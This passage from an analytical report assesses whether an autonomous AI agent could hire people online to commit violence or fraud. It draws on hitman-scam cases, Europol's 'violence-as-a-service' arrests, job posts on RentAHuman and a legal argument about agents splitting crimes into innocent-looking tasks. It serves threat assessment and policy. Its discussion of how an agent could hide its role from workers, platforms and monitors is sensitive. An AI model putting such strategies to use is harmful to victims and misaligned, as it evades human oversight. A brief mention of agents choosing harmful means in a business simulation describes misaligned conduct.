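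The site had no killers, so its customers got nothing for their money. They left a written record of what they wanted and, in some cases, of what they had paid. Monteiro shared his findings with Carl Miller, a writer who had spent time with a British cybercrime unit, and Miller arranged a meeting with the UK's National Crime Agency. Monteiro gave its officers a list of cases around the world, with the most serious first. Similar sites followed under other names. Miller later told the story in the podcast *Kill List*.

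A person who tries to order a killing from a fake site can still commit the murder himself. The FBI learned that a customer had paid Besa Mafia $12,000 to have Amy Allwine, a woman in Minnesota, killed. The customer was her husband, Stephen, who was in the room when agents visited her at home and told her about the order. He later drugged her, shot her and tried to make her death look like suicide.

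Miller says that the local investigator knew nothing of the order and nearly closed the case as a suicide before tests revealed blood that someone had cleaned up. Investigators later found that the husband's computer held the digital wallet used to pay the site, and the payment, for which he had received nothing, became evidence against him.

An AI agent acting alone in Allwine's position could not have committed the murder itself after the site failed to deliver, so a fraudulent site can take such an agent's money and end the plot. If a person is behind the order, police have to treat the intended victim as being in danger even if they know the killers are imaginary, because that person may commit the murder.

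The agent might also be easier to cheat. If it had searched the web for evidence that Besa Mafia was genuine, it would have found the praise that Yura had paid for. It would also have found Monteiro's warnings, and a careful agent might have believed them. It would then have known that the site was a fraud, but it still would not have known where to find a killer.

The burned car is the one part of the case that should worry someone assessing the threat, because Yura had no killers but apparently had little difficulty getting a car set on fire. According to Rhysider, Yura hired someone to make the threatening video, and Monteiro says that other critics of the site received similar treatment. It is unclear whose cars were burned and what the people who burned them knew.

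### Could a patient agent find a real killer?

Arguably, though, if one advertised killer in a hundred is genuine, a person will probably give up before finding him, while an AI agent can keep trying.

Suppose each contact has a chance *r* of being a real killer who will do the job and a chance *s* of being an officer or someone who goes to the police. All the others are frauds who keep the deposit and say nothing. If the agent continues until it meets one of the first two, the chance that it finds the killer first is

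*r* / (*r* + *s*)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. With invented values of 1% for *r* and 5% for *s*, the agent has about a 17% chance of reaching a killer before it reaches someone who will tell the police. On average, it would meet about sixteen frauds before reaching either, which would cost nearly $80,000 at a $5,000 deposit each. Patience and money can get an agent past the frauds, but they don't change the ratio of killers to people who will tell the police.

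The formula assumes that the plot ends at the first report, but an agent without an owner could carry on under a new name, since nobody can arrest it. By then, the police may know who the target is and be able to warn or protect that person. A warning can fail, as it did in the Allwine case, though there the person who had ordered the killing lived with the victim and heard the warning too.

An agent could improve its chances only by distinguishing real killers from undercover police and scammers, which is hard to do through messages. Few people order a second murder, so customers can't learn from experience as they do on drug markets, and leaving a positive review would mean confessing to murder.

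A real professional may also not be looking for customers. The University of Cape Town's *Life and death as a gang hitman in Cape Town* describes research in which almost all the hitmen had gone through a complex process of socialisation, tests and training, much as in Central American gangs. They killed for the gangs' own purposes, such as retribution and control of the drug trade. Such a man would have little reason to answer an outsider online unless someone in the gang vouched for the buyer.

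A stronger version of the reply is that an agent doesn't need a professional. Most known contract killers in Britain were first-timers, and far more people might kill once for money than do it for a living. But the agent would have to ask many people who had never considered murder, and any of them could go to the police. The first-timers in the best-described cases also had some tie to the client, such as friendship or a love affair, which may be much of why they agreed. An agent with only money to offer would have to find people who would kill without such a tie.

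## Violence ordered online from strangers

Since April 2025, police in Europe have arrested hundreds of people over violence ordered by message. Many of the attackers had no tie to the client and did not know who he was, but they knew they had agreed to shoot someone or set something on fire. These cases are therefore the strongest evidence that an anonymous client can recruit people who know they are committing a crime.

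Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls this business violence-as-a-service. A client orders an attack, a chain of recruiters and enablers arranges it, and a hired perpetrator carries it out.

### Four roles

Europol identifies four roles in these crimes, according to Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts*. The instigator orders and pays for the crime, usually from another country. The recruiter looks for someone to commit it, mostly on encrypted messaging apps and gaming platforms. The enabler arranges tools, contacts, logistics and money. The perpetrator commits the crime and is now often a minor with no criminal record.

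A husband who wants his wife killed traditionally has to approach the killer himself. In the chain Europol describes, the recruiter does this, so the perpetrator never has to judge the instigator. If anyone checks the instigator, it is probably the recruiter or the network he works for.

Criminal networks that sell violence may not accept strangers as clients. Europol's assessment of organised crime in Europe, *EU SOCTA 2025* (2025), identifies score-settling between and within criminal networks as the most common trigger for such violence. Its main example is a dispute in the drug trade, after which a criminal network was paid to carry out bombings and kidnappings in Germany. According to the assessment, only a small number of networks are known to use or provide violence-as-a-service. A teenager's willingness to work for an unknown client is therefore poor evidence that a network would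 accept one. An AI agent might find it easier to recruit perpetrators directly than to become a network's customer, but it would then also have to do the work of the recruiter and the enabler.

### The GRIMM arrests

In April 2025, Europol and several national police forces launched a taskforce called GRIMM against violence ordered online. It made 193 arrests in its first six months, according to Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM*. TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* (2025) lists those arrested as 84 recruiters, 63 perpetrators, 40 enablers and 6 instigators.

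Instigators made up only 3% of the total, but this doesn't necessarily mean that clients nearly always escape. One instigator can order many attacks, so there are probably far fewer instigators than perpetrators to arrest. The taskforce also set out to stop the people who provide the service, according to the Norwegian police's *Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (2025). This may have raised the number of recruiters arrested.

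GRIMM made 280 arrests and identified more than 1,400 people in its first year (Blackburn, 2026, *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads*). Investigators had linked minors to at least ten contract killings since the taskforce began, and to more than 100 other crimes, including bombings and kidnappings, according to an ABC News investigation (Katersky, Pezenik and colleagues, 2026, *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'*). By June 2026, investigators had found more than 15,000 online accounts but only about 1,500 people. Either many of these people used several accounts, or police had yet to work out who was behind most of the accounts.

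Police can catch some instigators. In October 2026, Europol announced five arrests that police in Spain, Morocco and France had made in August and September. The announcement, reprinted in Albanian Daily News' *Ordering Violence from Abroad* (2026), describes the suspects as people who ordered attacks, found perpetrators or coordinated crimes from abroad. One of them, a 21-year-old Swede, is suspected of involvement in around 20 serious violent offences. He allegedly trained young recruits to kill with guns and explosives he supplied.

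### Sweden and the Foxtrot network

Europol says the problem grew in Sweden before it spread across Europe. Children under 15 cannot be prosecuted in Sweden, and Blackburn reports that this makes them valuable to gangs.

One of the men arrested in Morocco is a 21-year-old Swede suspected of a leading role in Foxtrot, a Swedish criminal network. He was wanted for instigating violent crimes in Sweden and Norway. If the accusation is correct, he did not need to be in either country to order an attack there, but he had the support of a criminal organisation.

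Katersky and colleagues use court records to describe a killing in Stockholm. A 16-year-old was in debt, and another teenager he knew offered to bring him into encrypted group chats where he could find paid criminal jobs. He took one. On a Sunday evening in March 2025, he came up behind a group of friends who had just left a gym and opened fire, wounding one and killing Rio, a boy his own age. The friends were not the intended targets. Less than an hour later, police found the shooter a few hundred feet away with the gun still in his jacket, waiting for a taxi that someone had ordered for him. A court convicted him of murder and sentenced him to nine and a half years.

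This case leaves little doubt that a job offered in a group chat can end in a death. But someone the boy knew brought him into the chat, and other people helped with the attack, at least by ordering the taxi. Whoever ordered the killing had also wanted someone else dead.

### Recruits for Russia and Iran

Governments now recruit in much the same way. The best-documented example is Russia, which has paid strangers to carry out arson, sabotage and surveillance in countries that support Ukraine.

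The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation, and the think tank GLOBSEC keep a dataset of such attacks. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal affiliation to Russian intelligence, and money was their main motive. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because many become public only when an investigation ends. German authorities alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, mostly without identifying who was responsible.

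In *Russia's low-level agents*, Schuurman (2026) analysed a separate dataset of 145 people. More than a third of them had taken part in several operations, and over a quarter had worked in several countries. This casts doubt on the common description of such recruits as disposable. Someone on his third job has usually dealt with his handlers before and has some idea whether they pay, unlike a provider hearing from a stranger for the first time.

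The numbers are larger in Ukraine itself. *How Russia recruits Ukrainians to attack their own country* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that the country's security service arrested more than 800 Ukrainians in two years for crimes ordered by Russian services, from arson to murder. On the other side, ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, reports that people whom pro-Ukrainian actors paid or duped online commit a growing share of the sabotage inside Russia. People have taken such jobs in several countries and for opposing sides, despite the risk of severe punishment.

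Warrell and Miller (2026) interviewed police and intelligence officials in six countries for *The teens drawn to acts of mayhem* and found that Iran has copied the approach. In June 2026, a London court heard that a Swedish crime group used by the Iranian regime had hired a Norwegian teenager to murder someone in Britain. In Gothenburg, a 13-year-old was caught firing shots at an Israeli defence company's site, according to Fox News' *Iran recruiting children to attack Israeli targets across Europe amid setbacks*.

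The Norwegian's case suggests that Iran sometimes relies on an existing gang to find people. ICCT found few Russian incidents in Scandinavia despite the region's support for Ukraine. It suggests one possible explanation is that Russia subcontracted some of its operations there to Iran, which could use the Foxtrot gang. If this hypothesis is right, even a state with its own intelligence services found it useful to go through people who already had contacts.

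The table compares what the main counts found about recruits.

| Who was counted | Ages | Pay and repeat work |
|---|---|---|
| Minors hired for violence in western Europe, from April 2025 (Katersky and colleagues) | Recruiters approach children as young as 13 | €3,000 to €40,000 offered in Sweden, often never paid |
| 172 perpetrators for Russia in Europe, 2022 to 2026 (ICCT) | 11 were under 18 and 14 were aged 18 to 21 | A few hundred euros for most who travelled to the target country, and often several thousand for committed supporters of Russia |
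| 145 agents for Russia in Europe, 2022 to 2025 (Schuurman) | Typically mid-thirties | More than a third took part in several operations |
| Over 800 people arrested in Ukraine in two years (The Irish Times) | More than a quarter of those arrested since 2024 were minors, some as young as 11 | Many said they only wanted to make quick money |

Only about 15% of perpetrators in ICCT's dataset were 21 or younger, although news reports concentrate on teenagers. The dataset may miss some minors because, as Warrell and Miller point out, courts restrict what journalists can report about them. The trend towards younger recruits may also be partly a matter of perception, as EUCPN, the EU's crime prevention network, suggests it may be for drug gangs. Many adults accept these jobs, including unemployed or indebted people in their thirties to fifties. Youth therefore only partly explains why recruits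 check their clients so little.

### Why recruits ask so few questions

In June 2026, a British court convicted Roman Lavrynovych, a 22-year-old Ukrainian, over arson attacks on property linked to Keir Starmer, who was prime minister when they happened. Lavrynovych took his instructions from someone he knew as "EL Money". Reuters' *Amateur saboteurs* reports that he is one of a growing number of mainly young men found guilty in Britain of serious crimes for shadowy online figures, and that most such men were never paid.

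Lavrynovych could know that arson is a crime without knowing who EL Money was. Many of the people arrested in Ukraine say they did not know they were working for Russia. This may be true, though it is also convenient to say after an arrest. Their claim is only about who the client was. Normunds Mežviets, the head of Latvia's security service, told Warrell and Miller that anyone who isn't "a total blockhead" understands sooner or later what he is doing.

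A careful provider would worry that the client was a police officer, especially since police have repeatedly infiltrated messaging services that criminals trusted, but these recruits seem mostly concerned with other things. The Stockholm gunman had a debt to pay off. Andy Kraag, who leads the investigation at Europol, says recruiters tell children the job is just like the games they play. A Europol spokesperson told Katersky and colleagues that some recruits also want respect and to feel they belong to a famous gang.

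The provider's inequality from the section on enforcement shows how much these mistakes matter. Suppose a recruit expects to receive €3,000, has no expenses and would pay only €5,000 to avoid arrest. He could accept up to about a 38% chance that the client is working with the police. If he knew that he had only a 40% chance of being paid, and would pay €300,000 to avoid arrest, he should refuse the same job once that chance passed 0.4%. The figures are invented, but the recruiter can create most of the difference between these two limits by misleading him.

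A child too young to prosecute does face less legal risk, and the networks know this. The Norwegian police describe using young perpetrators as a calculated way for criminals to reduce their own risk.

Some recruits, however, are reassured because they trust the person who introduces them, even if the client is a stranger. ICCT found that friends were crucial in recruiting the youngest perpetrators. Ukrainian refugees from occupied areas often heard from someone they had known before the war who now worked for Russian military intelligence, and some operations relied on contacts made in prison. None of the datasets shows how many recruits agreed without such an introduction, which is the most important figure for judging whether an AI agent with no personal contacts could recruit people.

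ICCT found that recruits often began with simple tasks for very small payments and moved on to more serious ones for more money. This is probably the most useful finding for parents and teachers, because it means an odd, well-paid errand for an online stranger is worth asking about even if it looks harmless. Europol also advises parents to watch for sudden changes in behaviour and expensive new belongings that a child can't explain.

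### How often the attacks succeed

The German broadcaster DW reported that the first version of the ICCT dataset covered 110 acts. Perpetrators carried out 89 of them, and the authorities foiled 21. The 81% completion rate is much higher than the 46% in the Australian study of contract killings, but it is probably an overestimate because foiled plots are less likely to become public. If only one foiled plot in three had become public, the true rate would be about 59%. Counting successful attacks that nobody traced to Russia would raise it again.

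The comparison with contract killing is also unfair because the tasks differ so much. Russia's incidents include fires and explosions, but also putting up stickers and pouring paint over Jewish sites in Paris. Almost anyone can put up a sticker, so a completion rate that includes such tasks is a poor guide to how often a hired stranger would manage to kill someone.

Recruits who attempt an attack may still fail to achieve its purpose. In Lithuania in 2024, two men who had travelled from Spain tried to burn equipment at a company supplying Ukraine's army but failed to set it alight. In Hamburg, according to Global Initiative, a young Dutchman brought in to shoot a senior figure in Chechen organised crime was arrested, as was his victim, who survived. Kraag says that most of the children get caught because they have no idea what they are doing. Europol says that recruits increasingly know little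 about the victim or the place, which puts bystanders at risk.

Some clients can tolerate this. Slidstvo.Info, a Ukrainian investigative outlet, describes two young Moldovans who set fire to a Ukrainian train station in April 2025. The fire caused no major disruption, police caught both men within 48 hours, and they received ten-year sentences. But one of them had filmed the fire while holding up an anti-Ukrainian message, and a pro-Russian channel presented the video as the work of Ukrainian dissidents, so the attack still succeeded as propaganda. Catherine De Bolle, then the head of Europol, told Warrell and Miller that recruiters treat a child as a "fire-and-forget weapon" because they lose nothing if the child dies or is arrested.

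CNA's *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025) draws the same distinction for Russian intelligence as a whole. Using many unskilled recruits makes operations less precise and more likely to fail, but the operations can still cause widespread damage and fear. A buyer who wants general disruption can therefore benefit from unskilled recruits, but each mistake matters much more to a buyer who needs a particular person dead or a particular building destroyed.

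### Could an AI agent be the client?

Lavrynovych knew EL Money only as a name on a screen. If an AI agent had written the same messages, he would have had little chance of noticing, and little reason to care as long as he believed he would be paid. States already hide their part in these offers. A Dutch official quoted by Hvylya said the offers don't reveal that they come from Russia or Iran. An AI agent would be hiding that it isn't human, from recruits who are already used to knowing nothing about their client.

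The best argument that an anonymous AI agent could recruit someone for violence is that people already commit violence on orders from strangers online. I think this argument largely succeeds in showing that the perpetrator's own checks would not prevent the recruitment.

 The rest of the chain is harder to replace.

| Role | What an AI agent could do itself | What it would still need people for |
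|---|---|---|
| Instigator | Choose a target, promise money and, if it has funds, pay | Standing with a criminal network, if it wants to hire one |
| Recruiter | Write to many people in many languages and keep up the conversation | Introductions from friends |
| Enabler | Book transport and send money | Guns, explosives and training |
| Perpetrator | Nothing | The attack itself |

The entries are inferences from the human cases. They suggest the kind of attack matters a great deal. Someone who agrees to burn a car can usually manage without an enabler, but a teenager who agrees to shoot a stranger needs someone to get him a gun. An agent would have to hire that person too. Anyone able to supply illegal guns probably has more criminal experience than the teenager, and so more reason to ask who the client is.

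Europol reports that networks sometimes use online group chats to recruit helpers for surveillance and logistics, one task at a time. An agent might try to assemble a team the same way. Each extra person adds to the risk that someone will fail or go to the police. Even so, roughly 90% of the perpetrators in the Russian cases acted with at least one other person.

Human networks also have the advantage of reputation. An agent can't make a boy a member of a famous gang, but it could claim to speak for one. Recruiters already use false identities of this kind. ICCT describes Russian-backed channels that posed as British right-wing extremists and encouraged attacks on mosques. A false claim is less useful when a recruit asks around or expects the gang to protect him afterwards.

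People who support a client's cause may also seek the client out. ICCT found 26 people with clear pro-Kremlin views, and some had approached Russian intelligence themselves. They included the leader of a group that burned down a London warehouse holding equipment for Ukraine. LRT, Lithuania's public broadcaster, reports that the group also had orders to kidnap and kill a Russian businessman who opposed the Kremlin. These recruits wanted to work for Russia specifically, so an unknown client with no cause would not have attracted them in the same way.

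A gang can threaten a recruit by sending someone to their home, which an agent can't do without hiring another person. But threats can also work at a distance. *Russia Recruits Ukrainian Children for Sabotage* describes a boy who left a bomb outside a Ukrainian police station in December 2024. He said he had not wanted to do it, but feared his handlers would set off the bomb in his hands. It exploded almost as soon as he put it down, and he narrowly survived. He had good reason to believe the threat because he was holding a real bomb. An agent that had supplied nothing would have to make its threats believable using only words.

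### What officials say about AI

Officials often mention AI when they discuss this kind of recruitment, but they offer much less evidence about AI's role than about the recruitment itself. De Bolle told Katersky and colleagues that AI, together with the number of young people online, had made the digital world "heaven for criminal networks", but she did not describe a case in which AI recruited anyone. In its 2025 assessment, Europol predicted that fully autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks run entirely by AI.

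Fortune (2026) reports Europol's finding that AI-powered bots boosted recruitment for terrorist groups and promoted their ideologies. This is evidence that software already helps draw people towards violence. But spreading propaganda to a large audience is much easier than persuading one person to carry out a particular attack for money, and people still ran these groups.

EL PACCTO 2.0's *Study on the recruitment of organised crime through AI*, part of an EU-funded programme with Latin America, comes closest to addressing the question of an AI buyer. It found that criminals mostly use ordinary commercial tools, such as language models, translation software and voice cloning, to reach more people at lower cost. It calls recruitment with no human involved "nascent but already credible", but its summary gives no example, so "credible" is probably a judgement about where the technology is heading.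 Europol similarly expects autonomous systems to automate parts of online fraud, according to Riehle's summary of the agency's 2026 assessment of internet crime.

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it would be for most crimes. Police who arrest a recruit may find only a screen name and some messages on his phone, which wouldn't necessarily reveal whether a person or an AI agent had hired him. To find out, they would usually have to trace the client, whom they arrest less often than anyone else in the chain.

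## Hiring people who do not know the purpose

Someone who agrees to start a fire for a stranger online knows he is committing a crime. An AI agent could avoid such people, and most of their screening, by hiring workers who think they are running ordinary errands, as the worker in the TaskRabbit test did.

This approach works only if every task looks lawful to the person doing it, which is easy to arrange for some crimes and nearly impossible for others.

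### Job posts on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, the independent researchers Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar collected the 303 job posts publicly visible there on 20 February. Of these, 204 came through the site's ordinary web pages and 99, about a third, came through channels built for software.

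People can also post through software channels, so a post from one doesn't prove that an agent acted on its own. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for other signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Another poster asked for results to be sent to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which makes sense only for a program. These signs are good evidence that software posted the jobs, but they don't show who wanted the work done. The figures could also undercount automated posts, because software that operates a web browser would look like a person.

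Journalists have also doubted how independent the agents are. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, reports that a Wired journalist who looked for work on the site found founders closely managing supposedly autonomous agents to promote their start-ups. Workers had little chance of telling the difference. The site's records described the client as human in 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 from the software channels.

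Two coders independently read every post and marked those relevant to security. Their agreement was strong, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then sorted the suspect posts into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Posts | Median pay offered |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts or photographing places | 12 | $10 |
| Creating fraudulent accounts | 8 | $13 |
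| Faking interest on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Signing up to services to collect referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |
| Posing as someone else in job interviews or at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Helping with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |

The median price of $25 per worker in the study's abstract covers all the posts, including harmless ones, so the class medians are a better guide to the price of such work. The classes add up to only 35 posts, but a later part of the study reports 51 abusive ones without explaining the difference. Roughly 12% or 17% of the posts were suspect, depending on which count is right.

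Some of the suspect posts look innocent. Seven of the 12 posts in the largest class came from an automated system that asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours, and another asked for photographs of a glacier. The coders also flagged a request to bring a cold soft drink to a man in Barcelona. Krook quotes what appears to be the same advertisement, in which the agent explains that the man is its owner. Mehta and Deshkumar worry that the same method would work for a sinister purpose. That concern is fair, but the drink request is not evidence that anyone has used the method that way. A post that asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them is much more troubling.

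The study is also better evidence of what clients asked for than of what they got. According to its figures, clients had filled only 0.8% of the places they offered. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no record of a hired worker. To see how the site treated workers, one researcher applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent proof. The client never accepted the application or paid. The researchers suspect that some clients routinely get work done at the application stage, before they owe anyone money. A single trial can't show how common this is, and few people would do a day's work before being hired.

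The site may offer agents a body, as it advertises, but more than nine in ten of the posts in its first weeks allowed people to work remotely.

Mehta and Deshkumar then tested whether simple screening would have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules to detect signs such as requests to create accounts or very large numbers of places at low pay. The rules flagged 52 posts, 51 of which the coders had judged abusive. But the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the posts and tested them on the same ones, so the rules would probably do worse on new posts. Mehta and Deshkumar call the rules a minimum. The result still shows that the crudest abuse was easy to spot and that the site was doing little to stop it.

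### How the site has changed

RentAHuman almost certainly launched in 2026, not in 2025 as Krook writes. Becher writes that Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reproduces Liteplo's post of 2 February saying he had launched it the night before. Y Combinator, an investor in the company, also gives 2026 as the founding year in its profile, *RentAHuman*.

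RentAHuman had more than 590,000 registered workers by 11 March, according to Becher. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, put sign-ups at more than 776,000 in July. In early December, the company claimed more than 787,000 profiles on its homepage. If these counts measure the same thing, growth nearly stopped after July.

The number of workers is a poor guide to the number of jobs. In March, Becher counted 11,300 open jobs, and Tani said that workers had completed about 5,500 by then. The first figure may be too high, because the site may have been counting places for workers rather than posts. In February, it advertised 12,049 jobs, which is exactly the number of places in the 303 posts that Mehta and Deshkumar collected. Such a surplus of workers helps a dishonest client, since someone competing with dozens of others for an errand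 has less reason to be choosy about who is asking.

The December homepage advertises verification of workers' profiles, review of the proof they send, and payment held in escrow. It mentions no check on the people or agents who hire them. Hirers may still be checked, since a homepage is an advertisement, but the omission suggests that the site's operators think customers care more about whether workers can be trusted. The site can exclude people. When JURIST's author tried to register from Iran, he was told that paid jobs were not available in his country.

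### Krook's criminal mastermind

Krook argues that an AI agent could soon mastermind a crime by dividing it into tasks that are lawful in themselves and giving them to workers who each see only one. JURIST makes the same argument and adds that software could write hundreds of small tasks in the time a person takes to write an email.

Krook mainly considers who would be guilty. Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty mind, such as an intention to cause harm. In his example, the workers carry out the acts without knowing the purpose. The agent has this information, but the law treats it as property, which can't have a guilty mind.

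English law has long addressed a version of this problem with the innocent-agent principle, in which the "agent" is the human who acts. A person who commits a crime by using someone who doesn't know what he is doing is as guilty as if he had done it himself. Krook illustrates this with an old case in which a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and, not knowing it was poisoned, gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder and did not convict his wife.

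The principle moves responsibility from the unwitting person to whoever used him. This works well if a human chose the crime, but if an AI agent chose it by itself, responsibility moves to software, and no person is left to hold responsible. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by machines whose actions their makers could not foresee.

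Krook considers who would be liable in five scenarios. The agent is not liable in any of them, and the table shows his conclusions about the humans.

| Scenario | User | Developer of the AI | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| A user orders a crime | Liable | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
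| Several users instruct the agent together | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Agents instruct other agents, which hire people | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Counting the agent as a fourth party, Krook gets 20 outcomes. He finds clear liability in one, conditional liability in ten and none in nine, and concludes that the law needs reform. The count makes the gap look wider than it is. Five of the nine outcomes without liability are for the agent, one in each scenario, and nobody thinks the law has failed because a tool can't be convicted. A sixth is for a user nobody can identify. The obstacle there is finding him, since a court could convict him if he were found.

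The important question for a victim is whether anyone is answerable. The gap in accountability is most serious in the first scenario, in which a user asks for something lawful and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. Krook imagines a user who asks an agent to make lots of money and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. In the *Claude Coke* experiments, agents with a simulated business to rescue often chose harmful ways to do it, which suggests that Krook's example is not far-fetched.

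Even here, the user could face a civil claim for negligence if he failed to take reasonable care and the harm was foreseeable, and English law treats extreme negligence as a crime. Krook accepts this but doubts that users can foresee what an agent will do. He also expects that excuse to weaken as the dangers become common knowledge. It has probably weakened already, since someone who gave an agent money and a vague goal in December 2026 had far more warning than someone who did so a year earlier.

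A JURIST commentary raises a related problem with contracts. If an agent hires a worker and never pays, the worker may not know whether to sue the agent's developer, the company that owns the account or the platform. In 1986, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described a company with no humans in it. The commentary draws on his work to argue that the law should look at who actually has control, whatever the paperwork says. On that view, a person who gives an agent a budget and leaves it running could not easily claim to be a bystander.

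### When ignorance stops being an excuse

The innocent-agent principle protects workers only while they are innocent. Krook cites an English rule that a person can't be guilty of helping with a crime unless he knows the essential facts that make it one. A worker who suspects the truth and decides not to ask may still be guilty, because courts can treat wilful ignorance much like knowledge.

If a job gradually starts to look wrong, an unwitting worker either stops or carries on more or less knowing its purpose. A worker who carries on has the same reasons as any other criminal to worry about who the client is and to want more money. An agent can therefore lose the advantage of an innocent workforce halfway through a plan, when part of the work is done and several people can describe it.

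Innocent people also make good witnesses. A courier who was tricked has good reason to show the police his messages, while an arsonist protects himself by keeping quiet. The platform will probably have its own records of the job. According to a JURIST article, RentAHuman handled payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so a human client who pays that way leaves his name with a bank.

### Which crimes can be divided

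The most important objection to Krook is that serious crimes usually need at least one person who understands what is going on. Humans have been able to use the same method for decades by hiring couriers, drivers and odd-job men under false pretences. They sometimes do, but it has not become a major way of committing violent crime, which suggests it is harder than it sounds.

For online abuse, the second half of this objection is wrong. Earlier research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of jobs on the freelance site Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating accounts in bulk or solving captchas. Humans were dividing this kind of work into small paid tasks long before AI agents could, and the suspect posts on RentAHuman mostly offer the same kind of work.

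The objection is much stronger for violence. The poisoned apple case does not answer it. The wife committed the fatal act without knowing it, but Saunders had poisoned the apple himself. An AI agent could not physically do that, so it would need someone to prepare whatever did the harm. That person would probably realise what it was for, even if the person who carried out the last step did not.

The table applies this reasoning to different kinds of harm. The entries are inferences, since no study has tested them.

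| Harm | How much unwitting workers could do | What is most likely to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | Most of it | Screening of job posts, and checks by the banks and websites involved |
| Gathering information about a person or place | Most of it | A worker who wonders why a stranger wants to know |
| Moving stolen money or goods | Much of it | Bank checks, and workers who have heard warnings about such jobs |
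| Arson and other serious damage | Some of the preparation | The person who causes the damage can see what he is doing |
| Assault or murder | Some of the preparation | The attacker almost always knows |

Information-gathering deserves the most attention, because it can lead to violence even if no worker knows the purpose. A man who is willing to attack a former partner himself may only need to hire people to find out where she is, and they don't need to know why he is asking. An agent acting alone would still have to recruit one person to carry out the attack knowingly. Dividing the work can reduce the number of knowing recruits an agent needs, but rarely to zero for a violent crime.

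Dividing a job into smaller parts also has a cost, because each extra worker is another person who might notice something odd and report it. If one worker doing the whole job would have a 10% chance of reporting it, then splitting the job among ten people helps only if each of them has less than about a 1% chance. If each still has a 5% chance, independently of the others, the risk that somebody reports it rises to about 40%. Very small tasks may well arouse very little suspicion, so splitting can pay. But an unusual request can seem stranger when it comes without any context, and an honest worker has no reason not to mention it to a friend. (The figures are invented.)

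The workers also have to do their tasks properly. If each of ten workers has an 80% chance of completing his part, all ten will do so only about 11% of the time. An agent can post a failed task again, but that takes time and brings in another person. On a site where clients had filled so few of the places they offered, even learning whether a worker is reliable could take a while.

AI could make this method more common, because planning dozens of errands, answering questions about them and combining the results is tedious for a person and easy for software. The method's past rarity is a poor guide to the future if this tedium is what kept human criminals from using it. But if the obstacle was that somebody has to commit the violent act knowingly, easier planning won't remove it. The tedium probably mattered most for fraud and surveillance, so those crimes are the most likely to increase.

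Dividing a plan into innocent tasks hides its purpose only from the workers. The agent that divides the plan has to work with all of it, unless separate agents each handle a part. A company that monitors its models may therefore be able to see a crime that no worker could recognise. Krook's last scenario is harder to monitor because agents from several companies could each handle one part.

### What platforms could do

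Job platforms have put a lot of effort into checking workers. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* offers researchers double their money back if its bot checks identify a participant in their study as non-human, and describes bank-standard identity checks. RentAHuman offered workers a verified account for $9.99 a month, according to Becher. These checks protect clients from fake workers, but a worker worried about a fake client would need the platform to check clients in the same way.

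Mehta and Deshkumar suggest several safeguards. A platform could limit how quickly one account posts jobs and require a human to approve risky ones. It could tell workers whether a post came through a software channel and warn them about types of job that criminals often use. It could also stop clients from closing a job after applications arrive unless they pay or formally reject the applicants. These measures would not stop a patient criminal from posting errands, but they would slow him down and make him easier to trace.

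Some platforms already screen the jobs that clients post. Terac's *Opportunity Policy* says that AI automatically checks every posted task against its rules, which ban planning violence, financial fraud and illegal weapons trafficking. Such screening mostly judges one post at a time, so it should catch a client who openly asks for fraudulent accounts but will miss an errand that is harmless by itself. Krook's mastermind relies on errands of this kind. To catch them, a platform would have to compare the jobs that a client posts over time, and a client who used several platforms could still keep any one of them from seeing all the jobs.

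Identity checks on clients would probably do more. An agent couldn't pass a properly run check without a person's help or a stolen identity. A human criminal could pass one, but the platform would then know who had ordered every task. But the checks would inconvenience honest clients, and a young company with far more workers than jobs has little incentive to turn customers away.

Workers can partly protect themselves by asking what a job is for. They have good reason to refuse if the client gets impatient with the question or wants to move payment off the platform. Asking helps more with a strange delivery than with a photograph of a shopfront, which hardly anyone would think to question.

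### What the law could do

Krook rejects punishing AI agents, for practical reasons. If a court banned one copy of a model, the user could start another. Banning the whole model would also shut down the copies that had done nothing wrong. He prefers to make humans responsible, and he proposes changes for each group.

Users and workers would face strict liability, meaning liability without proof of a guilty mind, for risks that are common knowledge. Users would also commit an offence by knowingly getting around a model's safeguards. For users who lose control of an agent, Krook borrows from the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal responsible for what it does after it escapes. Developers would face strict liability for risks to society as a whole, and courts could judge a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as they can in Australia. A company could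 then not escape blame on the grounds that no single employee had intended or foreseen the harm.

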